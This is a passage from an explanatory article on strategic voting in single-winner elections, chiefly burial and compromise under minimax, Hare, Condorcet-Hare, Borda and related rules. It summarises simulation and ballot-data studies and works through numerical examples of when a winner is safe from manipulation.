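| **Approval** | 37.4 | 11.8 | 47.1 | 47.2 |

The plurality results show roughly how noisy these figures are. Burial does nothing under plurality, so the rate for compromising alone should match the rate for both strategies together. The two rates differ by one percentage point, about what one would expect by chance.

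The five-point gap for minimax is too big to explain that way. Compromising alone almost never works under minimax, since it can't defeat a sincere Condorcet winner, but it can rescue a burial that would otherwise fail. Here is an election where that happens:

- 35 voters rank ABC
- 13 voters rank BAC
- 27 voters rank BCA
- 12 voters rank CAB
- 13 voters rank CBA

B beats A by 53 to 47 and C by 75 to 25, so B is the Condorcet winner. C beats A by 52 to 48. If the 35 ABC voters bury B, C beats both rivals and wins, which is the worst result for those voters.

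But the 12 CAB voters also prefer A to B. If they compromise by voting ACB while the others bury, A beats C by 60 to 40. There is now a cycle. The most votes cast against A in any pairwise contest is 53, compared with 60 against B and 60 against C, so minimax elects A. Neither burial nor compromise alone could have elected A, whom all 47 voters prefer to B.

Across all eight rules and all three kinds of electorate, the combined strategy, in which strategists put their candidate first and the sincere winner last, succeeds in about 95% of the elections where any strategy could. Most opportunities therefore don't require a more elaborate plan.

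Hare and two-round runoff are the exceptions, at 67% and 55%. Green-Armytage suggests that many of their remaining cases need push-over, in which voters support a weak opponent. Hare's overall rate is low with a few candidates but rises quickly as more run. With 30 candidates, the combined strategy works in 71.5% of spatial elections under Hare, compared with 75.9% under minimax.

### Condorcet-Hare and the number of issues

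Green-Armytage tests the Condorcet-Hare rules in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*. The reported rates cover every kind of strategy, but all the strategists must cast the same ballot. This restriction makes the computation manageable, but it also means that the rates are lower bounds.

With three candidates and four issues, the strategists succeed in 1.3% of elections under Condorcet-Hare and 19.8% under minimax. With one issue, Condorcet-Hare loses almost all of this advantage, and the rates are 14.0% and 15.2%.

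A test that requires identical ballots would miss some successful strategies. In the earlier election with 48 ABC voters, for example, A could win under Condorcet-Hare only if some of them voted ACB and others CAB.

Rates for Hare can correct for this, because with three candidates, Hare and Condorcet-Hare are open to manipulation in exactly the same elections. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* reports rates for Hare with no restriction on the ballots, and these should also hold for Condorcet-Hare, apart from sampling error.

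| Issues | Condorcet-Hare, identical ballots | Hare, any ballots | Minimax, any ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 14.0% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| **2** | 3.8% | 6.5% | 18.7% |
| **4** | 1.3% | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| **16** | 0.2% | 1.2% | 19.2% |

With four issues, the corrected figure for Condorcet-Hare is more than twice the original, though still less than a sixth of minimax's. With one issue, Condorcet-Hare comes out slightly more vulnerable than minimax.

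The likely reason is that a central candidate on a line can lose first preferences to rivals on both sides. Suppose A stands at −0.5, B at 0.1 and C at 0.6, and the voters' positions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 100 voters, about 42 are closest to A, 22 to B and 36 to C. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 58 to 42 and C by 64 to 36, but has the fewest first preferences.

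If A's 42 supporters bury B, C beats B by 78 to 22, which creates a cycle. Condorcet-Hare eliminates B, and A then beats C by 52 to 48. Under minimax the same burial elects C, because 52 voters oppose C in C's worst contest, while 58 oppose A in A's worst. No group can gain in this election under minimax, whatever ballots it casts.

When voters care about several issues, three candidates rarely stand in a line. The most central candidate can then win voters in directions where neither rival is close, which makes it easier to get more than a third of the first preferences. That share is enough to protect the candidate from burial under Condorcet-Hare.

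How much weight should the one-issue result get? In a later study, Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that one dimension is a poor model of elections to public office. It implies that only the two candidates at the ends of the line are ever anyone's last choice, and real ballots don't look like that. They think it would suit a vote on something like how much to spend on a project. (The 100-voter election has the same feature.)

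Adding candidates makes strategy easier under both kinds of rule, but the gap between them remains. In four dimensions with six candidates, strategists casting identical ballots succeed in about 7% of elections under the Condorcet-Hare rules and 48% under minimax.

### Fifty-four rules and a German survey

Green-Armytage and colleagues compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections from six sources, including impartial culture, two spatial models, the American survey and a German survey called Politbarometer. They built 126,637 elections from Politbarometer, which has asked people to rate politicians about once a month since 1977.

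Their last source is a model called impartial anonymous culture. Unlike impartial culture, it makes every possible division of the voters among the rankings equally likely, so one ranking may be far more common than another. It can be simulated by putting one ballot of each kind in an urn, then repeatedly drawing a ballot at random and returning it with a second copy. Each draw makes that ranking more likely to be drawn again.

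The table shows how often any strategy, including burial, would work in the German elections.

| Rule | Vulnerable elections |
|---|---|
| **Hare and Condorcet-Hare** | 2.0% |
| **Cardinal-weighted pairwise, stretched ratings** | 9.6% |
| **Minimax** | 15.4% |
| **Nanson** | 15.4% |
| **Baldwin** | 15.6% |
| **Plurality** | 22.5% |
| **Black** | 23.1% |
| **Cardinal-weighted pairwise, raw ratings** | 28.0% |
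| **Approval** | 28.1% |
| **Score, stretched ratings** | 29.7% |
| **Coombs** | 34.3% |
| **Borda** | 37.7% |
| **Score, raw ratings** | 81.9% |

With three candidates, the figure for minimax also applies to ranked pairs and Schulze. Under these three rules, voters could use burial successfully about eight times as often as under Condorcet-Hare.

Green-Armytage hoped that cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison would make false cycles harder to exploit. The two rows for this method show that it does if sincere voters stretch their ratings, giving their favourite the top score and their last choice the bottom one. If they use the survey ratings as they are, the method does worse than minimax. A strategist can always use the whole scale, so sincere voters who use only part of it have less influence. The same difference appears under score voting, where stretching the ratings cuts the rate from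 82% to 30%.

The German survey, the American survey, the eight-issue spatial model and impartial anonymous culture give very similar results. In each, Hare and Condorcet-Hare are the hardest rules to manipulate, apart from electing the first choice on a randomly chosen ballot. One-issue and impartial-culture elections are the outliers. Since the results from real opinions are similar to those from two quite different mathematical models, the ordering in the table probably doesn't depend much on how the elections were generated.

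### Why random rankings exaggerate the danger

Impartial culture produces elections that are almost tied. If 99 voters rank three candidates at random, the typical margin between any two candidates is about 10 votes. About 16 or 17 voters hold each ranking, so if everyone who ranks ABC buries B, the margin between B and C shifts by about 33 votes.

The imbalance grows with the electorate. With 9,999 voters, a typical margin is about 100 votes, while the same burial shifts it by more than 3,300. Because the groups of strategists are so much larger than the leads they need to overturn, they nearly always find a way to win. In Green-Armytage's simulations, some strategy works under minimax in 35.2% of three-candidate elections with nine voters, 95.1% with 99 voters and almost all with 999. In the spatial model, the number of voters makes little difference.

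Under impartial culture, Hare's rate is 16.0% with 99 voters and 16.6% with 999, but most of the other rules end up close to 100%. Because rates this similar make the rules hard to compare, Durand uses a version of impartial culture in which one ranking is more popular than the rest.

Impartial culture can also produce a sharp contrast that disappears under other models. Smith published an example on his website, which campaigns for score voting. He tested burial in four-candidate elections under what he calls the random elections model, which is impartial culture with a very large electorate. His test is narrower than Green-Armytage's because only voters who rank the beneficiary first and the target second take part, and they move the target to last place.

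Smith proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance that burial works in this test falls to zero under Black's rule and rises to 100% under Baldwin's rule, although both rules use Borda scores.

An example with 1.2 million voters shows why the two rules differ so sharply. Call the target C, the beneficiary X and the other candidates Y and Z. Before the burial, the four candidates' Borda scores differ only by chance, by a few thousand points. About 100,000 voters rank X first and C second. When they move C to last place, C loses about 200,000 points, Y and Z gain about 100,000 each, and X's score stays the same.

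Burial can't make X the Condorcet winner, so X needs the highest Borda score to win under Black's rule. X is now far behind Y and Z on that score, so one of them almost certainly wins, and the buriers may end up with their last choice.

(Smith's proof says that if C was the sincere Condorcet winner, nobody will be the Condorcet winner after the burial. That is not quite right, because Y might beat everyone. But the theorem survives, since the buriers fail in that case too.)

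Under Baldwin's rule, C now has by far the lowest Borda score and goes out first. Smith chooses X to be the candidate who would have won without C, so X wins.

Smith then repeated the test with what he calls the Dirichlet model, in which some rankings can be much more common than others. The contrast between the two rules disappears:

| Rule | Random elections | Dirichlet model |
|---|---|---|
| **Black** | Approaches 0% | 29.5% |
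| **Baldwin** | Approaches 100% | At least 17.1% |
| **Minimax** | 42.9% | 27.4% |
| **Copeland, fixed tie-break** | 82.2% | 32.3% |

Black's rule goes from the safest of the four to about as vulnerable as the others. Smith concedes that random elections are not very realistic and that the Dirichlet model comes closer to races with two strong candidates, the kind Benham had in mind. The German survey elections also weaken the case for Black's rule, which is more open to strategy in them than Baldwin's. The theorems are correct, but they are a weak reason to choose Black's rule for a real election.

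Smith also guesses, without running a simulation, that burial would work about half the time under Condorcet-Hare in random elections with four candidates. This looks far too high. Green-Armytage found that some strategy, whether burial or another, works under Hare in only 34.1% of such elections with 999 voters. Adding a Condorcet provision to Hare can't make more elections vulnerable, so the rate for the simplest Condorcet-Hare rule can't be above 34.1%.

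### An opportunity is not an attempt

All these programs compute a strategy from the full set of ballots, while real voters have to rely on polls, if there are any. The programs also assume that every strategist follows the plan exactly and that everyone else keeps voting sincerely, even if the plan is obvious.

The simulation therefore counts every vulnerable election equally, even if it would be hard to exploit or a small mistake would elect the strategists' last choice. In the 100-voter election, minimax elects A only if at least 41 of A's 45 supporters bury B, but this election counts the same as one that two or three buriers could swing.

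Some of the coalitions would probably not form. In the election where burial needed help from compromising, the 12 CAB voters had to rank A above their favourite, C. But if they expect the 35 ABC voters to bury B anyway, they should vote sincerely, because C will then win. Knowing this, the ABC voters might hesitate to bury B. The simulation still counts the election as vulnerable, because all 47 voters prefer A to B.

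Green-Armytage and colleagues recognise these problems and suggest that future measures could account for the size of the coalition, whether its members would stick together, the risk of the strategy backfiring and how easily other voters could block it. In the meantime, they think it reasonable to expect more actual manipulation under rules that offer more opportunities for it, other things being equal.

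In the four-issue model, compromising works in 20% of three-candidate elections under plurality, and burial works in 15% under minimax. Those rates are close, but the strategies may differ in other ways. A plurality voter only has to abandon a candidate she expects to lose, whereas a minimax voter has to help a candidate she likes less than the one she is burying and trust that he won't win.

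## How strong must a winner be to be safe, and how often is that so on real ballots?

The simulations show in how many elections strategic voters could have changed the winner, but not what the safe elections have in common. A candidate is a resistant Condorcet winner if, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters rank that candidate above both. Such a winner is safe under every Condorcet rule. Under some of these rules, a weaker condition is enough, and in 2026 Durand worked out how much weaker it can be.

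### Pair-safe winners

In the earlier 100-voter election, A's supporters want to beat B under minimax. Since 55 voters rank B above A, A can win only if more than 55 rank C above B. The 40 voters who rank B above both A and C will not do so, but the other 60 either rank C above B already or support A and can bury B below C. Up to 60 voters can therefore rank C above B, which is enough for the burial to work.

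A candidate is safe if he is **pair-safe**, meaning that for any two rivals, more voters rank him above both than prefer the first rival to him. B isn't pair-safe, because only 40 voters rank him above both rivals, while 45 prefer A to him.

B narrowly misses being safe. Suppose three of the ABC voters sincerely ranked BAC instead. Then 43 voters would rank B above both rivals, and only 42 would prefer A to B. If all 42 buried B, 57 voters would rank C above B, but 58 would rank B above A, and minimax would still elect B.

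The same condition protects a candidate under ranked pairs and Schulze because, like minimax, they never elect A if B's lowest vote total in any contest is higher than A's total against B. Young's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest ballots removed to become the Condorcet winner. It lacks this property, but Durand proves with a different argument that a pair-safe candidate is safe there too.

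A winner who isn't pair-safe may still be safe. Durand gives an example with 11 voters:

- 5 voters rank BAC
- 4 voters rank ACB
- 2 voters rank CAB

A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2. Only four voters rank A above both rivals, while five prefer B to A, so A isn't pair-safe. But if the five BAC voters bury A by casting BCA, C beats A by 7 to 4. C already beats B by 6 to 5, so the buriers make their last choice the Condorcet winner. Other insincere ballots wouldn't help them either, because B loses to both rivals however they vote.

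The two CAB voters can't elect C either. Nine voters rank A above C, and at most seven can rank B above A. If the two vote CBA, minimax elects B, their last choice.

The condition misses cases like this because it only measures how badly a dark horse could beat the target. It doesn't account for whether the beneficiary would beat the dark horse, which a cycle also requires.

### Set-safe winners

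With four or more candidates, buriers can use several dark horses at once. Minimax looks only at the target's worst defeat, so extra defeats do no further harm. Under other rules they add up. Durand has an example with 19 voters:

- 2 voters rank ABCD
- 6 voters rank BACD
- 5 voters rank CABD
- 6 voters rank DABC

A is the Condorcet winner and is pair-safe because, for every pair of rivals, at least seven voters rank A above both, while at most six prefer any one rival to A. If the six BACD voters bury A by voting BCDA, A still beats B by 13 to 6 but loses to C by 11 to 8 and to D by 12 to 7.

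Minimax still elects A, who has 12 voters against him in his worst contest, compared with 13 for B. Kemeny's rule elects the top candidate in the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, measured by adding up the voters who disagree with it on each pair of candidates. The ranking BCDA has 45 such disagreements and ABCD has 46, so B wins. Nanson's rule also elects B, because it eliminates A, whose Borda score of 28 is below the average of 28.5.

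B loses to A by seven votes, while A loses to C by three and to D by five. Each of A's losses is smaller than B's loss to A, but together they total eight votes.

A candidate T is **set-safe** if his margin over each rival D is larger than the total of all the losing margins that D's supporters could force on him:

margin of T over D > sum of max(0, *n* − 2*N*) over every other candidate E

Here *n* is the number of voters and *N* is the number who rank T above both D and E. In the example, with B as the rival, the left side is 7 and the right side is (19 − 16) + (19 − 14) = 8, so A fails.

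Durand proves that a set-safe candidate can't lose to a coalition under Baldwin, Nanson or Kemeny. Baldwin and Nanson depend on Borda scores, so every dark horse who gains on the target lowers the same total, the target's Borda score. In a three-candidate race only one dark horse is possible, so set-safe and pair-safe mean the same thing.

Dodgson's rule is an exception. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. In one of Durand's examples, with 100 voters, buriers make a set-safe candidate A lose to C by 60 to 40. A needs 11 more votes against C, but even on the ballots where A is closest behind C, another candidate is ranked between them. Each vote therefore takes two swaps, for a total of 22. The beneficiary needs only 15 swaps and wins.

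### How many first preferences are enough?

Hare and the Condorcet-Hare rules have a separate condition, the Super Condorcet Winner, who has more than an average share of first preferences in every group of candidates that includes him. With three candidates, all of these conditions come down to how many first preferences a Condorcet winner has:

| Rules | He is certainly safe if his first preferences exceed | B, with 40 |
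|---|---|---|
| **Hare, Condorcet-Hare** | A third of the voters (33⅓) | Safe |
| **Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young, Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny** | The number who prefer either rival to him (45) | Not guaranteed |
| **Every Condorcet rule, including Black** | Half the voters (50) | Not guaranteed |

With more candidates, every resistant Condorcet winner is set-safe and every set-safe candidate is pair-safe, but the condition for Hare, being a Super Condorcet Winner, neither implies nor follows from any of these. The earlier candidate with one first preference out of nine was resistant but not a Super Condorcet Winner, while A in the 11-voter election is a Super Condorcet Winner but isn't even pair-safe.

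### A model with one favoured ranking

To compare the rules, Durand uses the Perturbed Culture model, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967 to study how often there is no Condorcet winner. Each voter adopts one particular ranking with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The higher this probability, the more opinion leans towards that ranking. When it is zero, the model is the same as impartial culture.

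Suppose 1,000 voters rank five candidates and the favoured ranking, ABCDE, gets an extra 16% of the voters. A typical electorate then has 160 voters who share that ranking, plus 840 spread evenly over all 120 possible rankings, seven to each.

All 160 voters rank A above any two given rivals, and so do a third of the other 840, for a total of 440. Half of the 840, or 420, prefer a given rival to A. Since 440 is more than 420, A is pair-safe, and minimax is safe from burial here.

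A is not safe under Baldwin's rule. His margin over each rival is 160, but each of the three available dark horses could beat him by 120 (1,000 − 880), for a total of 360. He is also not resistant, because 440 is less than half of the 1,000 ballots. He is safe under Hare, because he has 328 first preferences when the average is 200, and he stays above average whichever rivals drop out.

Repeating the calculation with other percentages shows where each rule becomes safe. For minimax, the two counts are equal when the favoured ranking gets an extra one-seventh of the voters. For Baldwin with five candidates, the threshold is one-fifth, where A's margin of 200 equals the total of three possible losses of about 67 each.

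Durand proves that these are sharp thresholds. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition could succeed approaches 100% below the threshold and zero above it, and it does so exponentially fast. With *m* candidates, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Threshold | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare, Condorcet-Hare** | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Two-round runoff** | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0% | 9.1% | 20% |
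| **Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young** | 1/7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| **Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson** | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 14.3% | 20% | 25% |
| **Plurality** | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 14.3% | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| **Black** | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Borda** | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Baldwin's threshold rises with the number of candidates because each additional candidate is another dark horse, while Minimax's stays the same because buriers can use only one.

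Hare's threshold of zero means that any lead, however small, is enough to make the winner safe once the electorate is large enough, but a very small lead may need a very large electorate. De Panafieu and colleagues calculate that when no ranking is favoured, the share of manipulable elections under Hare settles at 17% with three candidates, 50% with five and 91% with 11. Under two-round runoff, the share reaches 100% with only four. Hare therefore needs some front-runner, as the other rules do, but a much weaker one is enough.

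### Why Black's rule comes out worst

The worst threshold a Condorcet rule can have is one quarter, because the favoured candidate is resistant above it. Black's rule has this threshold with three or more candidates. Copeland's rule has it with five or more, but with fewer candidates its threshold depends on how it breaks ties.

Black's method does badly because it gives a target so little protection once he stops being the Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter election, A needs 41 buriers to win under minimax but only 36 under Black's method. Those 36 are enough to make C beat B, which leaves no Condorcet winner, and A then wins on Borda scores with 110 to B's 104 and C's 86.

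Yet in Smith's test on random rankings, burial almost never worked under Black. In the example with 1.2 million voters, where X's supporters bury C and the dark horses are Y and Z, each candidate starts with about 1.8 million Borda points. What happens next depends on who takes part and how they vote:

| Strategy | X | Y and Z, each | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 voters (X first, C second) move C to last | 1.8 million | 1.9 million | 1.6 million |
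| All 600,000 who prefer X to C move C to last | 1.8 million | 2.0 million | 1.4 million |
| The same 600,000 vote XYZC or XZYC, half each | 2.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.4 million |

The first row is Smith's test. Adding more buriers, as in the second row, helps only Y and Z. The third row follows the strategy in Durand's proof, in which everyone who prefers X to C also moves X to the top. Y and Z now beat C, and X beats Y and Z. If C was the sincere Condorcet winner, he still beats X, so Black's rule uses the Borda scores and elects X.

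Smith's result holds for burial on its own, but a coalition that also compromises gets round it. Half of its members put Y second and half put Z second, so that neither collects too many points. Splitting the votes this way hardly matters with two dark horses but becomes important with many. It also takes more organisation than telling everyone to put C last, which may be a point in Black's favour.

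### Films and city elections

Would any of this hold for real preferences? Durand tested it on two sets of ballots.

The political set comes from 162 American ranked-ballot elections collected by the reform group FairVote. Each had 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters, and most were for local offices such as mayor or city councillor. Voters often ranked only some of the candidates, so Durand filled in the rest of each ballot at random. Doing this 62 times for each election gave 10,044 profiles, or complete sets of ballots.

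The other set uses films as candidates. It draws on about 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, that Netflix once published. Groups of 3 to 11 films rated by the same users make 2,243 elections with at least 1,000 voters each. Durand again broke ties at random, five times for each election, which gives 11,215 profiles.

As in the simulations, a program then looked for a successful coalition in every profile under each rule. It sometimes couldn't determine whether one existed, but with five or more candidates this happened in no more than about 5% of profiles for any rule.

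In 2025, Durand found Hare safe in 95.9% of the Netflix profiles and 96.3% of the political ones. A Super Condorcet Winner, present in 94.1% and 96.2% of the profiles respectively, accounts for nearly all of these safe cases. On the Netflix profiles, the share of elections in which Hare is manipulable stays below 12% however many films are running.

The other rules fall into the families expected from the thresholds. With at least five candidates and undecided profiles excluded, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young have rates within half a percentage point of each other on both sets. The same is true among Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny and Dodgson. The rate for the minimax family is very close to the share of profiles with no pair-safe winner, so cases like the 11-voter election, where a winner is safe without being pair-safe, are rare in practice.

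The order of the families is also mostly as predicted. On the Netflix profiles, minimax, Baldwin and plurality are equally safe with three candidates, but minimax is the safest of the three when there are more. Black is consistently less safe than Baldwin. Two-round runoff is as safe as Hare with three candidates but gets worse as candidates are added. It becomes less safe than minimax at seven or eight candidates, while the model predicts this at nine.

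The model is less accurate for rules that depend on the bottom of the ballot. Coombs, for example, is more vulnerable than the model predicts. Durand suggests this is because the favoured ranking gives its top candidate extra first places but no fewer last places than most of his rivals.

Apart from Hare, rates are much lower on the political ballots than on the Netflix ones. An earlier round of tests on the same data helps to explain why. It found a resistant Condorcet winner in 41% of the political profiles but only 7% of the Netflix ones, so no Condorcet rule can be manipulable in more than 59% of the political profiles or 93% of the Netflix ones. Black's rule came close to both limits. Many of the political elections were lopsided, with one candidate holding a majority of first preferences in 37% of the profiles. Such races make little difference to Hare's rate because Hare is usually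 safe without them.

The order of the rules seems more trustworthy than the rates. The 10,044 political profiles come from only 162 elections, and many of those ballots had room for just three names. If a voter left out both the winner and a rival, half of the random completions rank the rival above the winner. Some of the potential buriers in these tests therefore never expressed that preference. Netflix users rated every film, but 11 films can't all get different ratings on a five-star scale, so chance also decides part of those rankings.

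The political ballots are suitable for studying burial in one respect. These elections used Hare, under which burial can't help, so voters had no good reason to misplace a strong rival.

### How much of this is burial?

The tests count every kind of strategy, so how far the rates reflect burial depends on the rule. For Hare, runoff and plurality, which are immune to burial, the rates reflect only other strategies.

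Durand reports that a Condorcet winner exists in 99.3% of the Netflix profiles and 99.98% of the political ones. Any coalition that defeats a Condorcet winner under a Condorcet rule must include voters who insincerely rank a dark horse above that winner. Manipulation under minimax, Baldwin or Black therefore involves burial in nearly every manipulable profile. Some coalitions also have to compromise, as with Black's rule above, so burial alone would succeed less often than the manipulation rates suggest.

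The same reasoning applies to the simplest Condorcet-Hare hybrid. Adding a Condorcet provision to Hare can't make more elections manipulable, so at most about 4% of the profiles in either set are open to a strategy that involves burial.

In the earlier tests, when all the strategists had to cast the same ballot, they succeeded under the Condorcet-Hare rules in no more than 1% of profiles. Under minimax, they could manipulate every vulnerable political profile either by casting identical ballots or by just moving the beneficiary to the top and the target to the bottom. Under the Condorcet-Hare rules, few profiles were manipulable, and more than three-quarters of those required a more complicated strategy.

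De Panafieu and colleagues think rates like these are better read as a measure of regret than as a forecast, because they show how often a group of sincere voters could see from the published ballots that they might have done better.

Durand's 2026 comparison leaves out approval, score, STAR and majority judgment because its model generates rankings, not ratings. In the earlier tests, which included them, approval, score and STAR were all manipulable more often than the worst possible Condorcet rule on both sets of ballots, while majority judgment was more vulnerable than minimax. But for the political elections, the ratings were evenly spaced scores based on each voter's ranking, so they don't measure how strongly voters felt.

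STAR's results varied the most. When strategists gave the beneficiary the top score and everyone else the bottom score, they never succeeded on the political ballots but succeeded in 80% of the Netflix profiles.

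## What happens if the other voters or candidates respond?

In all the tests so far, one group changes its ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. In the 100-voter election under minimax, A's 45 supporters bury B by voting ACB, and A wins. But 55 voters prefer B to A, and some of them could change their ballots too.

### Counter-burial

The 20 BAC voters can retaliate by burying A, voting BCA instead. Each one who does this moves a vote from A to C in their pairwise contest, which A would otherwise win by 65 to 35. If 16 do it, C beats A by 51 to 49. C already beats B by 60 to 40 because of the first burial, so C becomes the Condorcet winner, the worst result for both groups. Under minimax, C wins if only 11 do it, because C's 54 to 46 loss to A is then the smallest defeat in the cycle.

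Suppose each group votes as a bloc. The winner under minimax is then:

| | BAC voters stay sincere | BAC voters bury A |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters stay sincere** | B | B |
| **A's supporters bury B** | A | C |

If A's supporters are going to bury B whatever happens, the BAC voters can only decide whether A, their second choice, or C, their last, wins, so they should vote sincerely. Their threat to retaliate is therefore not credible if they can abandon it unnoticed when they vote.

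The BAC voters' threat to bury A works if they can commit to it first. A's supporters then have to choose between B and C, so they vote sincerely and B wins. The BAC voters lose nothing by carrying out the threat, because B then wins wherever they rank A. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither group can gain by changing only its own ballots. In one, A's supporters bury B and the BAC voters vote sincerely, and in the other the roles are reversed. Allies under approval voting face a similar game of chicken.

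A secret ballot makes such a commitment hard to prove. It is more believable if a party publicly tells its voters to rank A last and they usually follow its advice, or if the two groups expect to face each other again in later elections. It is also more believable if the BAC voters hardly care whether A or C wins, since they would then lose little by retaliating.

The risk of retaliation can be enough to deter A's supporters. If they rate A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0, as in the earlier examples with ratings, a successful burial gains them two points and a failed one loses them three. They do better on average by voting sincerely if the chance of retaliation is above 40%.

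C's supporters have a better reply. If six of the 15 CBA voters compromise by voting BCA, only 54 voters rank C above B, and minimax elects B again. These voters like A least, so compromising is in their interest as long as the BAC voters stay sincere. If they expect the BAC voters to retaliate, they do better to keep voting CBA and let C win. However, compromising makes C's support look smaller than it is, as it does under plurality.

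### Truncation, winning votes and margins

The BAC voters may not want to rank C above A. They could list only B instead, which takes votes from A without giving any to C. The effect depends on how minimax measures a defeat:

- **Winning votes:** the number of voters who rank the winner of the contest above the loser.
- **Margins:** that number minus the number who rank the loser above the winner.

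If everyone ranks all the candidates, the two measures always put the defeats in the same order. They can differ when voters truncate. Here are the contests if A's supporters bury B and all 20 BAC voters list only B:

| Contest | Result | Winning votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B beats A** | 55–45 | 55 | 10 |
| **C beats B** | 60–40 | 60 | 20 |
| **A beats C** | 45–35 | 45 | 10 |

C has the smallest defeat by winning votes and wins. By margins, A and C tie. (The version of minimax used so far also counts votes against a candidate in contests he wins, but it agrees with winning votes in these examples.)

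Supporters of winning votes can point out that this lets a majority stop a candidate from winning without misstating any preference. If none of the 55 voters who prefer B to A ranks A above anyone, A gets at most 45 votes against any other candidate, while B gets 55 against A. A's defeat therefore can't be the smallest in the cycle. Under margins, A can still win. If the 20 BCA voters also list only B, A beats C by 45 to 15, and A wins because its loss to B has the smallest margin.

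Winning votes also protect B better than margins do when A's supporters are the ones who truncate. In the election with 45 ABC, 10 BAC, 10 BCA and 35 CBA voters, suppose all 45 ABC voters list only A. C then beats B by 35 to 20. This is the smallest defeat in the cycle when measured by winning votes, so B still wins, but it is the largest when measured by margins, so B loses and A and C tie.

The case for margins is that a voter who leaves two candidates off her ballot has expressed no preference between them. Under margins, two such voters affect that contest the same way as two who disagree and cancel each other out, but under winning votes they don't. Winning votes also counts a 51–49 victory as stronger than a 45–10 one, although the voters who expressed a preference were much more united in the second.

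Winning votes seem better at resisting burial. But in the 100-voter election, truncation can only punish A's supporters by electing C, so it protects B only if A's supporters expect it and decide not to bury B.

### Are any ballots stable?

When there is a sincere Condorcet winner, most rules have at least one core equilibrium that elects him. Green-Armytage uses this term for a set of ballots where no group of voters can change its votes and elect someone all its members prefer.

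The proof uses the fact that under plurality, runoff, Hare, minimax, Coombs, approval and score voting, a majority can elect anyone it likes without knowing how the rest will vote. Suppose everyone gives the sincere Condorcet winner as much support as the ballot allows. Any group that prefers a particular other candidate is a minority, so if its members change their votes, the remaining majority still elects the Condorcet winner. Every core equilibrium must elect him, because otherwise the majority who prefer him to the winner could change their votes and elect him.

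The proof fails for the Borda count. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and 55 voters rank A first while 45 rank A last. The 55 give A 110 points, but they must also split 55 points between B and C, so one of those two gets at least 27½. The other 45 voters can give that candidate 90 more, which is enough to beat A. The 55 could then change their ballots to elect A, and each side could keep responding to the other without end. With three candidates, a majority needs more than four-sevenths of the voters to be sure of electing its choice under Borda.

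If the sincere preferences form a cycle, none of the eight rules has a core equilibrium, because a majority always prefers some other candidate to the winner and can elect that candidate.

These results show that a stable state exists, but they don't show that voters will reach it. It would also be strange for every ballot in a real election to rank the Condorcet winner first, though a much smaller change is enough in the 100-voter election. Once six CBA voters have moved B to the top, no group can benefit from changing its ballots under minimax. Those six voters would need to know in advance that B needed their help.

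### When everyone buries

If voters on both sides bury each other's candidate, the dark horse may win. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) provides a standard way to study such situations. Voters share beliefs about which candidates are likely to be in a close race for first place, and each casts the ballot that is best for her given those beliefs. The result is an equilibrium if it is consistent with those beliefs.

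The political scientist Burt Monroe extended this approach to burial in his 2001 conference paper *Raising Turkeys*. He argued that a candidate almost nobody wants can win in equilibrium under rules that reward burial, including Borda and Condorcet rules.

Suppose 50 voters sincerely rank ABC and 50 rank BAC, and all of them bury their second choice below C. Each candidate then has 100 Borda points, and every pairwise contest is tied at 50 votes each. C has as good a chance as A or B, even though every voter sincerely ranks him last. If C pulled ahead, some voters would stop burying to keep him out, but burying would look safe again once he fell behind, so he can stay in contention.

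*5 general voting pathologies*, an online essay, has a Borda example that is less evenly balanced. On sincere ballots, 49 voters rank ABD, 48 rank BAD and three rank DAB, so A beats B by 149 points to 145. If the 48 BAD voters bury A, A drops to 101 points and B wins. If all 49 of A's supporters then bury B, D wins with 103 points, although 97 of the 100 voters like D least. A would win with 101 points if only 45 or 46 of them buried B, but no campaign could reliably hit such a narrow range. If 48 or more bury B, D wins.

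*The DH3 "Dark Horse plus 3 rivals" pathology*, on Warren Smith's website, extends the argument to three strong candidates and a fourth, D, whom nobody takes seriously. The strong candidates have 31%, 32% and 37% of the voters behind them. Fearing that the others will do the same, each group puts D second, so the ballots are 31 ADBC, 32 BDCA and 37 CDAB. D beats A by 69 to 31, B by 68 to 32 and C by 63 to 37, and every Condorcet rule elects D. The page recommends score voting instead. (It also says that Hare would elect C. On these ballots, Hare would eliminate D and then A, and B would beat C by 63 to 37.)

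The arithmetic for Condorcet rules is right, but it is less clear why any voters would start burying. If only A's 31 supporters bury B and C below D, D still loses to both by 69 to 31, and every pairwise contest has the same winner as before. In a close Borda election, by contrast, even a few buriers can change the winner.

Benham replied to Smith that the factions could raise their chances from below 33% to about 50% without risking the "car-crash" of electing D. Two factions might do this by making a pact. If only A's and C's supporters bury, D beats B by 68 to 32, so B can no longer be the Condorcet winner. D still loses to A and C, so it isn't a threat.

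*DH3 utility calculation* disputes another reply, that burying is too risky to be worthwhile. It argues that a voter should compare the chance that her ballot elects her favourite with the chance that it elects D. Electing D takes more buriers than electing her favourite. If D needs 1,100 buriers out of 2,000 voters and each voter buries independently with a probability of at most a third, her ballot is less than 10⁻³⁰ times as likely to elect D as to elect her favourite, so burying is the better bet.

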